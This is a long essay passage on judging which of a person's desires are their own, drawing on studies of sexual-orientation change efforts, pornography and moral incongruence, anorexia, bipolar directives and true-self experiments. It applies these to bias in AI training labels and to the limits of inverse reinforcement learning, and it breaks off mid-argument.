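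The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987. It explained that almost all gay people in the United States go through a phase of finding their homosexuality unacceptable, and that doctors had rarely used the diagnosis. If nearly everyone with a desire wants to lose it at first and most later accept it, their wish is better evidence of how society treats the desire than of anything wrong with it.

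Some therapists went on offering treatment, and in 2003 they gained unexpected support from Robert Spitzer, whom Psychiatric News describes as instrumental in the 1973 decision. He published telephone interviews with 200 people who said they had become more heterosexual. He had recruited only people who reported a change, so he couldn't estimate how often the therapy worked. He also couldn't check whether their reports were true, as he conceded in *Spitzer Reassesses His 2003 Study of Reparative Therapy of Homosexuality* (2012). In a letter quoted by The American Prospect, he apologised to the gay community for "making unproven claims", and to anyone who had wasted time and energy on the therapy because of them. Whenever people say they have lost a desire they badly wanted to lose, their reports may be unreliable in the same way, since they have a motive to believe the desire is gone.

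Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*, reduced this problem by asking people in 2022 and again in 2024 how attracted they currently were to men and to women. The research team deliberately included both conservatives and liberals. The 315 participants were current or former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and most were gay, lesbian or bisexual. About three-quarters had at some point tried to reduce or eliminate their same-sex attraction. If they were like people in earlier studies, they usually did so without a therapist. In 2022, 43 participants were still trying or had stopped within the past year. In 2024, this was true of 16 of those 43.

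The efforts had no detectable effect on whom people were attracted to. On a seven-point scale, same-sex attraction changed by an average of 0.04 points among those who had been trying in 2022 and by −0.03 among the others.

The study also measured the wish itself, which the diary studies of everyday desires did not. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as one saying that it is unfair to be attracted to one's own sex. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who were trying to change averaged 3.7 and the others 2.0. But the two groups were about equally attracted to their own sex (6.1 and 6.0 out of 7), so the people who most wanted to lose the desire did not feel it more strongly. The groups differed most clearly in their religious lives. Those trying to change were more likely to still belong to the church (75% compared with 46%), went to services more often and agreed more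 with its teachings against homosexuality. They also had less support from family and friends.

By 2024 most of this group had stopped trying to change, but their average score for the wish had fallen only from 3.7 to 3.4. Many had apparently given up without fully accepting the attraction.

The harm these efforts do is harder to estimate. In 2022, people who were trying to change scored 9.7 on a 27-point depression scale, compared with 6.9 for the others, and a smaller gap remained two years later. Lefevor and colleagues could not show that the efforts caused the depression, because they had no measurements from before people first tried to change and 43% of the original participants did not return for the second survey.

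Researchers have disagreed on the same question using a nationally representative American survey. Meyer and Blosnich (2022) report that people who had gone through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having considered suicide, and 88% higher odds of a suicide attempt with minor injury. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, objected that some of them may have been suicidal before they tried to change. Looking only at current behaviour in the same data, he found no lasting harm. Meyer and Blosnich consider his corrections flawed. The size of the harm therefore remains uncertain, but Sullins studied people whose attempts had failed, and a lack of harm is not enough to justify a treatment that doesn't work.

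A better argument for taking the wish at face value comes from *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change*, a defence of such efforts. It holds that almost everyone who pursues them is an unusually active member of a religion that forbids homosexual behaviour, and that these people experience their faith as more central to who they are than their sexuality. Frankfurt's theory seems to support them, since they identify with the faith and not with the attraction. Some people may well reach that position after years of careful thought. But reflective endorsement requires, among other things, being able to think about the attraction without pressure, and someone who grew up hearing that they could lose their family and their salvation over it has never been able to do that.

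### Feeling addicted to pornography

Moral disapproval can also affect whether people describe a desire as an addiction. In *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, Grubbs, Perry and colleagues reviewed the research on people who believe they have a problem with pornography. They argue that people come to this belief in two ways. Some really do have trouble controlling their use. Others experience *moral incongruence*, meaning that they do something they think is wrong, and may feel addicted even if they seldom watch pornography.

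In a 2019 survey of about 2,000 American adults, also led by Grubbs, 11% of men and 3% of women agreed at least slightly that they were addicted to pornography. People were more likely to agree if they used more pornography, were religious or disapproved of their own use. Lewczuk, Glica and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence Model*, found that poor control, habits of use and moral incongruence each contributed separately to feeling addicted. Both disapproval and the amount people watch therefore help explain why they feel addicted.

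Critics have questioned how far the two routes can be separated. *Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence* asks whether feeling addicted because of moral incongruence is distinct from addiction. One reason to doubt it is that a man who keeps watching pornography although he thinks it wrong is failing to live by his own standards, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by losing control. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* blames the poor understanding of these problems mainly on research with small groups of similar people.

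Suppose two men each watch an hour of pornography a week, and only the one who thinks it sinful says he is addicted. His answer is poor evidence that he can't stop. It may still be good evidence that he objects to watching pornography, and perhaps to wanting to, though he could think the desire is natural and only the behaviour is wrong. Moral disapproval also isn't a sign that someone's wish to be rid of a desire isn't their own. Someone might come to dislike their interest in pornography after reading about how the industry treats performers, just as a vegetarian might wish she didn't crave bacon. Grubbs and colleagues give a reason to doubt people's reports of addiction, but not their values.

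The World Health Organization makes a similar distinction. Its current classification of diseases includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough for the diagnosis. Doctors must also find a lasting failure to control the behaviour. The 1980 diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality did not rule out distress that came entirely from moral disapproval.

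### Anorexia and the desire that patients endorse

People with anorexia nervosa may make the opposite mistake and endorse a desire that is killing them. *First, do no harm*, a paper on patients with severe anorexia, describes the illness's thoughts and behaviour as ego-syntonic, meaning consistent with how patients see themselves. An AI system that left alone every desire its user endorsed would leave this one alone.

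Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia for "Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa" (2006). Most understood the facts about their illness and could reason about them well. But the illness seemed to have affected what they cared about, so that for some, being thin mattered more than staying alive. One patient in related interviews resembles Frankfurt's willing addict. She said she couldn't let someone remove her anorexia with a magic wand, because it had become part of her.

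Other patients are more divided. *The ability to value*, a philosophical paper on how doctors assess patients' decisions, points out that many want very much to be thin but also don't want to die or suffer the effects of starvation. If a researcher asked such a patient only whether she wanted to lose her desire to be thin, she might say no, even if she desperately wanted to be free of its effects.

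Doctors usually judge whether a patient can make her own decisions by asking whether she can understand the relevant information, apply it to herself, reason about it and express a choice. Many people with anorexia can do all of this. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women with the illness, whose doctors judged that 46 of them had full capacity to make decisions. On average, they were 27 and had been ill for almost nine years, so many of them had hardly been adults without anorexia. Asking what such a patient wanted before she fell ill may therefore mean asking what she wanted as a child.

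Most British psychiatrists are nevertheless willing to discount a refusal of treatment. Tan, Doll and colleagues (2008) surveyed 686 of them for *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*. About 72% agreed that a refusal results from the illness and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes. But 36% agreed and 37% disagreed that people with severe anorexia want help even while refusing it. Many psychiatrists therefore seem to discount the refusal without being confident that the patient secretly wants help. They may be relying partly on their own values.

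Under the approach in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, doctors would assess how far a patient has "psychopathological values", such as preferring death to gaining weight, and could then judge her incapable of refusing treatment. *The ability to value* objects that clinicians shouldn't decide which values are correct. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes a further criticism, that some assessments are circular because they infer incapacity from the anorexia itself. This objection is serious, because if caring too much about thinness proves that a patient can't decide, no patient who cares that much could show that she had thought her decision through.

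Some doctors point instead to patients who are thankful for compulsory treatment once they have recovered. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* lists several papers that discuss this "retrospective gratitude". Their gratitude deserves some weight because they have experienced both illness and recovery. But recovery has changed what they care about, so their approval has the same weakness as praise for an appetite drug from someone whose interest in food it is dulling. This evidence also leaves out patients who died and those who avoid doctors because of how doctors treated them.

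### Instructions that people with bipolar disorder write for themselves

Bipolar disorder makes the comparison easier, because severe episodes of mania or depression usually end and often come back. People can look back on several episodes and plan for the next. Some want a *self-binding directive*, in which they consent in advance to hospital admission or treatment they expect to refuse when ill. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. The Netherlands has a specific law on such directives, while Germany does not.

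*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of British people with the disorder. Of 932 respondents, 77% thought it was a good idea for patients to be able to insist that doctors follow their advance plan even if the patient no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13% were neutral and 10% thought it was a bad idea.

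The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 people gave. Among those in favour, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. One described becoming suicidal in every episode and being convinced each time that these were "my true desires", but feeling grateful to be alive afterwards. During an episode, this person both wants to die and endorses that desire, so asking about second-order desires then would give the wrong answer.

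Of the 65 people who explained why they were against a directive for future episodes of illness, 26 said that their thinking when ill could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done and thought depression was far more dangerous, but expected that no psychiatrist would believe this. A directive that covered every kind of episode would treat this person's mania as something to prevent, when they wanted protection only from depression. Many others worried that a plan might be out of date by the time doctors used it.

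The survey has limits. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began by telling them that some people think such statements are a good idea. It also asked about the idea in general rather than offering anyone a directive to sign. But among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been in compulsory detention, compared with 25% of opponents, so some of the support came from people with first-hand experience of compulsory treatment.

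Nicotine changes what Ruth wants but mostly leaves her able to object to that desire. A severe bipolar episode can change both the desire and the person's view of it, though usually for a limited time. Anorexia can change both for years, and often begins before the person has an adult view to return to. So evidence from second-order desires is most useful when the illness or drug changes only the desire, and fairly useful when the person regularly recovers. It is least useful in anorexia, because the illness has altered the judgement researchers would rely on.

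### Regretting too much self-restraint

People can also be too hard on harmless desires. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) proposed that some people know they deny themselves too much, and commit to pleasure in advance to prevent it. Their studies included about 5,700 travellers waiting at an airport. Many chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet dinner, over a cash prize worth as much or more, although they could have used the cash to buy the luxury. They typically explained that they would have spent the cash on necessities.

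People were more likely to choose the luxury when the prize was further in the future or when they were less likely to win it. Kivetz and Simonson think this is because people feel less guilty about choosing a luxury they would get later or might not get at all. Some of the choices may have been mistakes, as with the gym contracts, and people probably think less carefully about a prize they don't expect to win. But carelessness doesn't explain the reasons people gave for their choices.

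The present-bias model can produce the same pattern. Suppose that Ruth books a concert. On the night, guilt about the money outweighs her enjoyment, at a net cost of 6, but she will have memories worth 10 afterwards. With a β of 0.5, she values going a month ahead at

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2,

so she buys a ticket. On the night she values it at

0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1,

and stays at home. The numbers are those of the tempting treat with the signs reversed. A preference reversal therefore doesn't always mean that someone has given in to pleasure, and a system that always sided with self-restraint would side with the guilt that Ruth had tried to plan around.

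Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that people's regrets also shift over time, because guilt about indulgence fades while the feeling of missing out grows. ("Hyperopia" is the medical term for long-sightedness.) In a longer draft, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a time they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the past week and others one from at least five years ago. They rated their regret from 1 to 7.

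| What they had chosen | Regret about a choice last week | Regret about a choice at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In another study, 69 students looked back on a winter break. Those thinking about the previous week's break mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Regret at missing out was even stronger among 24 alumni at a reunion who looked back 40 years.

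These results are suggestive, but the samples are small, and each person looked back over only one length of time. Someone recalling a choice from five years ago will probably think of a memorable one, such as missing a friend's wedding for work. It is also easy to regret studying once you have the degree, and alumni who were healthy and happy enough with their lives to attend a reunion may have forgotten why they studied.

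Attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. Kastner's Vienna thesis, *Let Your Older Self Decide* (2014), partly repeated a later experiment by Keinan and Kivetz. Participants chose to enter a lottery for either a concert voucher or a drugstore voucher. Those who first imagined how they would feel in ten years chose the concert more often than those who imagined nothing, but their choices did not differ statistically significantly from those of people who imagined the next day. Kastner kept only 81 of 145 participants and discarded a second sample, so this is weak support.

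FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* lists a 2022 replication of the finding that people come to regret what they didn't do more than what they did. The pattern appeared in three studies, though more weakly than in the original, but not in a fourth. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019) found that people's regret about eating unhealthy food grew over time rather than fading, especially if they cared a lot about self-control.

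Part of the disagreement may be about which choices count as failures. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, argue that people fail at self-control when they break their own long-term goals and expect to regret it, rather than whenever they choose pleasure. Someone who isn't on a diet has nothing to regret about a slice of cake. By the same reasoning, a person who wants to see more of her children might count answering emails on a Sunday as a failure, and her urge to work would then be the unwanted desire.

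### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster gave a general account of how circumstances can distort what people want. He discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, meaning that he has unknowingly adjusted what he wants to what is available. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning. If someone lowered the branch, a fox who had only adapted would probably want the grapes again, while one who had tasted them and found them sour would still refuse them.

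Elster was writing mainly about first-order preferences, but people can adapt their second-order desires too. A gay man in 1960 who could not live openly with a partner might come to wish he had desires that his society would let him satisfy. Adaptation can also hide an unwanted desire. A smoker who has failed to quit eight times may decide that she likes smoking, because that is less painful than wanting to quit and being unable to.

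### Whether any test separates these cases from the unwilling smoker

One way to test whether social pressure is producing a wish is to remove the pressure and see whether the wish remains. A smoker who wants to quit would probably still want to if nobody minded, because cigarettes would still damage her lungs. Many gay people stop wishing to be straight once they live among people who accept them.

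But the effects of pressure can last. Two years later, the Latter-day Saints who had been trying to change wished to be straight almost as much as before, though most had stopped trying. And leaving one community usually means joining another with its own expectations. Lefevor and colleagues warn that people who have rejected change efforts may blame those efforts for too much of their past pain, while people still pursuing them may overstate the benefits.

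The test can also reject wishes that deserve support. Suppose a man who grew up among racists moves to a city, makes friends of other races, and comes to wish he could lose the suspicion he still feels towards strangers who aren't white. If he moved back, the wish might fade within a year because it had depended on his friends' disapproval. He would still have been right to want to lose the suspicion.

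Several of the theories of reflective endorsement use full information as their standard. Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, and many want to quit for that reason. Better information might also help a person who denies herself too much, if she could see how little she would later care about the money. But how the information is presented could determine the result, since people may choose differently when they imagine ten years ahead than when they imagine tomorrow.

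Information has less effect in the other cases. Patients with anorexia can often recite the risks accurately and still refuse to eat. A gay man who learns that efforts to change sexual orientation don't work may stop trying but still wish to be rid of his attraction. If he believes that God condemns it, he and his critics will also disagree about what a fully informed person would know, and researchers can't settle that disagreement by giving him more information.

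A researcher could instead ask people with the same desire in many different settings whether they want to be rid of it. Fong and colleagues found that most smokers in each of the four countries they surveyed regretted having started. Among Lefevor and colleagues' participants, by contrast, the wish to be straight was much stronger in those who were trying to change, who were also more religious. This difference would help a system avoid treating a local taboo as a universal wish, but it is a difference of degree, because smokers' regret also rises with social disapproval.

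Agreement across settings can also come from a prejudice they all share. A 1950 survey of gay people in dozens of countries could have found a widespread wish to be straight. A system that learned from those answers would have helped people suppress their attraction, and each added country would have increased its confidence. Conversely, a wish found in only one setting may still be a person's own. Few people outside a monastery want to lose their desire for possessions, but a monk may want this after thinking about it for thirty years.

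Asking people "Would you still want to lose this desire if nobody else minded it?" would at least show which of them are objecting to other people's reactions. Ruth can answer yes because of her lungs. A gay man who answers no is objecting to how his neighbours react. The question works less well for the believer, who may reply that God would still mind, and it doesn't help with the patient who wouldn't let anyone take her anorexia away.

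## How outsiders judge which desire is a person's own

A psychiatrist who overrules an anorexia patient's refusal to eat is deciding which side of her inner conflict to treat as her own. Survey designers make a similar choice when they ask people whether they wish they wanted less cake, but not whether they wish they felt less guilty about eating it. So do workers who label training data for AI systems, if the label must state what someone "really" wants. An AI model faces the same choice when a user writes that half of him wants to leave his church. Psychologists have studied such judgements by describing someone with an inner conflict and asking participants which side belongs to that person's true self. The answers depend a lot on which side the participants themselves approve of.

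### Changes for the better and for the worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three experiments on when people think a change in someone reflects that person's true self. In one, 130 people read about characters who had changed, for example from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the reverse. Participants were more likely to think the change reflected the character's true self when it was for the better. In another, 201 people judged changes that either liberals or conservatives would welcome, and each side tended to think the changes it favoured reflected the true self.

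In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. In a case about alcoholism, about 65% of those who read about someone overcoming it said the change came from the true self, compared with 35% of those who read about someone becoming an alcoholic. In a case about a boss, however, participants were more likely to see the true self in the change for the worse (59%) than in the change for the better (44%).

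The political result was much stronger than in the original experiment. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 9, of how far a change came from the true self:

| | Changes meant to suit liberals | Changes meant to suit conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservative participants | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Conservatives rated the changes meant to suit liberals fairly highly, perhaps because one of them, from greedy to generous, would appeal to most conservatives too.

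*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, found that even people with a low opinion of humanity tend to think the true self is good. The tendency was about as strong in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as in the United States, so choosing more cynical judges or judges from more countries probably wouldn't remove it.

### The preacher and the humanist

The remaining experiment from 2014 had two versions, which Knobe describes in *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*. In one, a man called Mark is an evangelical Christian who teaches people to resist same-sex desires but has them himself, and openly calls this a personal struggle. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who teaches people to overcome prejudice against gay people but feels disgust towards them.

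Participants judged whether Mark's moral belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say the humanist's belief was part of his true self and the preacher's wasn't, while conservatives tended to say the opposite. So neither group consistently sided with reason or with feeling. If there is a fact about the preacher's true self, at least one group was wrong about it, although both had read the same description. A gay Latter-day Saint therefore couldn't have learned from a poll of outsiders whether his attraction or his faith was more truly his own.

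Lee and Feldman did not repeat this experiment, partly because American attitudes to religion are sensitive and changing fast. Its result is therefore less secure than the other two.

### Jim, who wishes he could stop feeling the pull

Mark struggles with his desire, but the descriptions don't clearly say that he wants to be rid of it. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) used a character, Jim, who clearly wants to be rid of his. Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to racial discrimination, and wishes he could stop feeling that way. In the reversed version, he believes in advancing his own race but feels drawn to equality, and wishes he could stop.

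Each of 54 students read one version and rated several statements from 1 ("strongly agree") to 9 ("strongly disagree").

| Statement | When the pull is towards equality | When the pull is towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim's true self draws him that way | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Jim actually values it | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Jim's feelings draw him that way | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Jim's beliefs draw him that way | 6.3 | 6.6 |

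On David Lewis's theory, Jim values neither equality nor discrimination in these cases, because he doesn't want to desire the one he feels drawn to. But the students leaned slightly towards saying that he valued equality (the midpoint of the scale is 5).

Newman and colleagues found the same tendency in judgements about weakness of will. One group read about a hired killer who resolves to quit but then kills again for money. Another read about a killer who resolves to carry on but is swayed by the feeling that killing is wrong, and looks for other work. Both men break a resolution, but on a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the weakness of will at 5.7 for the man who killed again and 2.7 for the man who didn't. People judging which of others' broken plans are lapses of self-control may therefore pick mostly the ones they disapprove of.

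Observers also discount a person's contentment when they think the person's life isn't morally good. In another experiment, 161 people read about characters who felt good almost every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. Participants rated the characters who lived morally good lives as happier than those who didn't (6.3 versus 5.2 out of 7). Observers would probably also doubt a willing addict who says he is glad of his craving.

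### Knobe's case against second-order desires

Knobe draws a strong conclusion from this research by comparing versions of a character called Sandra. In one version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people think the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers in Frankfurt's tradition would say this is because she rejects it. In another version, Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it so that she could fit in with friends who use the drug. Few people would conclude that the aversion isn't part of her true self. Knobe infers that people exclude the craving from Sandra's true self because it is a craving for heroin, and that her wish to lose it doesn't affect their judgment.

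To keep heroin from influencing the judgment, Knobe describes a student, Sandra, who is torn between studying two subjects, A and B. She stays up at night reading about A, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study B, and she wishes she didn't want to study A. According to Knobe, most people see the desire for A as closer to her true self, even though she rejects it.

He reports no data on any of the three Sandras. The experiment with Jim supports what he says about the aversion to heroin, since Jim also wants to lose an urge that most people approve of. But because both versions of Jim want to lose their urge, the experiment shows that approval matters without ruling out that the wish to lose the urge matters too. Testing this would require another version of Jim, who is drawn to equality and glad of it. If participants were much more likely to count this Jim's urge as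 part of his true self, that would show that second-order desires also matter.

Another experiment by Newman and colleagues supports Knobe more directly. It built on the psychologist David Pizarro's finding that people blame a man less for smashing a car's windows in a rage than for doing so after cool thought, but don't praise a woman less for giving a homeless man her jacket in a rush of compassion. Participants thought that people who acted on impulse were less in favour of their own desires than people who acted deliberately, by about as much for good acts (1.2 points) as for bad ones (1.4). Yet acting on impulse lowered the true-self ratings by a full point for bad acts and by almost nothing for good ones. This counts against the explanation that people blame the angry man less because they assume he wishes he were less angry. It also suggests that people can believe someone doesn't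 endorse an impulse and still treat it as the person's own.

The claim about the student is weaker. The closest evidence comes from *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, in which about 1,200 people judged decisions where someone's "gut" and "head" disagreed. Some decisions were morally neutral, such as whether to buy a sandwich, and others involved something bad, such as stealing one. Participants rated how much the person truly preferred to do the act, with 4 meaning no true preference either way. The average was 3.4 when the gut favoured the act and 3.2 when the head did. This small lean towards the gut was clear only when participants read about the head first, so "most people" is too strong. A conflict between instinct and deliberation also isn't quite the same as a wish to lose a desire.

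Whether the act was bad made about five times as much difference as whether the person's reflection backed the desire. Ratings averaged 4.0 for neutral acts and 2.6 for bad ones. This supports the main part of Knobe's argument, that outsiders' approval matters far more than the person's own reflection.

### What people believe about their own judgements

Participants in *The Head, Heart, and Soul* also explained their answers, and their explanations changed to match those answers. When the gut favoured the bad act, about 51% said the head revealed the person's true preference and 15% said the gut did. When the head favoured the bad act, 46% chose the gut and 15% the head.

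Few people seem to know that their own values affect these judgements. In a separate survey of 200 people, *The Head, Heart, and Soul* asked what reveals a true preference in moral decisions generally. Over half chose gut instinct, 30% chose careful thought, and only 11.5% chose whatever is good or right. Someone may therefore sincerely promise to keep their own values out of such judgements and still fail to do so.

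People apparently assume that someone they think well of has views closer to their own, which can bias their judgment of what he truly thinks. In one study, about 800 people read about someone who was undecided about abortion and was described as either good or bad deep down. They then rated what this person truly thought on a seven-point scale. Their answers were 2.1 points from their own view if the person was described as good and 2.8 points if he was described as bad.

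People judge themselves in much the same way. When participants imagined making the decision themselves, they were even less willing to say that they truly preferred the bad act (2.3, compared with 3.0 for someone else). Asking people directly about their desires keeps outsiders' values out of the answers, but people may still disown a desire because they are ashamed of it.

### Dementia and earlier instructions

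Doctors and relatives sometimes have to make this kind of judgement when a life depends on it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, who had severe dementia but seemed happy. Suppose Margo had once left written instructions not to treat her for any fatal illness if she developed dementia, and she now falls ill and asks for treatment. The traditional view in law and medical ethics is that her instructions should prevail, because she could understand and weigh the decision when she gave them and no longer can.

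*Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, by Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, describes a study in which Earp and colleagues (2023) asked people about a patient with dementia who could no longer make medical decisions. The overwhelming majority of those who thought the patient was still their true self followed the patient's current wishes over the earlier instructions.

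Toomey and colleagues then asked 1,445 Americans to imagine that the patient was a stranger, their best friend or themselves. In each case the patient now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before the dementia. When the patient had once refused treatment but now wanted it, 78% of participants would treat a stranger, but only 59% would treat themselves. Participants were thus more willing to enforce their own earlier wishes than other people's.

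Judgements about the stranger's true self also depended on what the stranger wanted. About 75% of participants thought the true self had survived in a cheerful stranger who now wanted treatment, but only 59% thought so of a depressed one who now refused it, though both had lost the same abilities. Outsiders may again have been seeing the true self in whatever they find good. When participants imagined themselves as the patient, the figures were nearly equal (51% and 53%).

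### Whether ordinary judgement settles the matter

These findings don't settle whose wishes a doctor should follow. *New VSED Advance Directive* considers people who have asked others to stop feeding them by mouth if they reach advanced dementia. It argues that a patient who then reaches for food has not revoked her instructions, because revoking them requires understanding what they are. One could object that her hunger matters whether or not she remembers any instructions, but a poll showing that most people would feed her wouldn't refute the argument.

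Frankfurt can reply to Knobe in the same way. His hierarchy is an account of what makes a will someone's own, and it could be right even if most people use "true self" for whatever they admire.

This reply creates a problem for philosophers in this tradition, because they rely on readers' reactions to cases, above all to the unwilling addict. If readers side with the addict because they disapprove of heroin, their reaction is no evidence that his second-order desire has authority. Ruth's case has the same flaw, since readers may disapprove of smoking. Sandra's choice between two subjects is a fairer test, and it is much less obvious that anyone should help her to stop wanting to study A.

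People also differ in whether they are more content to have followed reason or feeling. *True to which self?*, which covers 3,264 people, found that those who rely more on reason than on feelings are more satisfied when they resist a temptation. An outsider who always favours reason, or always favours feeling, will therefore misjudge many people.

### Labels that record the labeller's values

Suppose that workers label 1,000 desires that people have described online, and mark each as wanted or unwanted. The desires divide like this:

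| | The person wants to lose it | The person is content with it |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers disapprove of the desire | 700 | 100 |
| Labellers approve of the desire | 50 | 150 |

If the labellers simply mark every desire they disapprove of as unwanted, they will be right about

700 + 150 = 850

of them, or 85%. That looks respectable, and it happens only because the desires people reject are mostly ones that others disapprove of too, a correlation that Knobe thinks may have misled philosophers. But the labellers are wrong about all 100 people who are content with a desire that others dislike, and about all 50 who want to lose one that others admire. An AI system trained on these labels would nag a contented smoker to quit, and would encourage a man's ambition when he longs to care less about his career.

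Adding labellers doesn't correct an error they share, and when they disagree, a majority vote hides the disagreement. A mostly liberal panel would probably label the preacher's desire for men as his own, and a mostly conservative one would probably label it as unwanted. In either case, the dataset would contain a single answer with no sign of uncertainty.

The experiment with Jim suggests a partial remedy. Participants rated his feelings and beliefs about the same whether he was pulled towards equality or discrimination, but their own values affected their answers about what he valued and who he was deep down. With only 54 students, the experiment could have missed a small bias in the ratings of feelings and beliefs, but it still seems safer to ask labellers whether a person *said* they wanted to lose a desire than to ask what the person really wants.

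Developers can also test human or AI labellers with reversed pairs like the two Jims, where the desire changes but the wish to lose it stays the same. If the label changes too, the labeller is judging the desire instead of reporting the wish. Labellers should be free to leave the label blank if someone hasn't said how they regard a desire.

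## Why behaviour alone cannot show which desires are unwanted

A system that learned what people want from records of what they do would avoid labellers' biases, since it wouldn't need labellers. But it would have to assume how well people pursue their goals, because this can't be inferred from the records.

### Inferring goals from actions

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to earn as much *reward* as possible, where the reward is a score chosen by the program's designers. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but it is much harder to write down a score for cleaning a table well. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a record of someone's actions and looks for the rewards that would explain them.

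Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Its developers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%.

Like other value learning from choices, inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule linking wants to actions, usually that people choose better options more often but make random errors. If two options are worth V₁ and V₂ to someone, the chance that they choose the first is

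e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂).

Suppose Sam drinks four beers on 95% of nights. If a sober evening is worth 0 to him, the rule implies that the beers are worth about 3, because e³ / (e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95. A system that used this estimate to do Sam's shopping would keep his fridge stocked with beer.

Even if Sam never made a mistake, more than one set of rewards would fit his behaviour. Doubling all the rewards, for instance, would not change which option is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains a less obvious case, in which someone gets a bonus on entering a situation and loses it on leaving. The bonus has no effect on what they should do, so their behaviour can't reveal it. These ambiguities are fairly mild, and observing someone in enough different environments can resolve many of them. The ambiguity about unwanted desires is worse, because it comes from people's mistakes.

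### Three drinkers who behave alike

Suppose first that Sam is content. The beers give him a pleasure of 8, and the tiredness and headaches they cause the next day are worth −5 to him, so he values the beers at 8 − 5 = 3.

Now suppose that the next day costs him 10, and that he has a present bias with a β of 0.5. On the night, he values the beers at

8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3.

He therefore drinks exactly as often as the contented Sam. But by the standards he holds when calmer, each evening of drinking leaves him worse off by 2, so a full fridge harms him even though it helps the contented Sam.

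We could try to tell them apart by having them order their drinks a week ahead. The contented Sam would still value the beers at 3, but the present-biased Sam would value them at

0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 10 = −1,

and would usually decline them. This seems to settle the matter until we consider a third Sam. He has the same pleasure of 8 and cost of 5 as the contented one, and judges them correctly on the night. When he plans ahead, though, he is too hard on himself and counts every cost at 1.8 times its true size:

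8 − 1.8 × 5 = −1.

| | Value he puts on the beers a week ahead | Value he puts on them that night | True balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Present-biased | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Too strict in advance | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The second and third Sams make the same orders and drink the same amount, but the second makes his mistake at night and the third makes his when he orders. The third Sam is also plausible, since he resembles the travellers in Kivetz and Simonson's studies who thought they denied themselves too much. To tell the two apart, we have to decide which of Sam's choices is the mistake, and we can't do that from a list of his choices.

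Even if we knew which Sam we had, we wouldn't know whether he wanted to be rid of his desire, because the rewards don't include how he regards his craving. The present-biased Sam may want to drink less but enjoy looking forward to a beer all afternoon, while the contented Sam may drink because the craving makes sober evenings miserable, and might be delighted if it vanished.

### The impossibility result

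Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair that satisfies

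p(R) = π.

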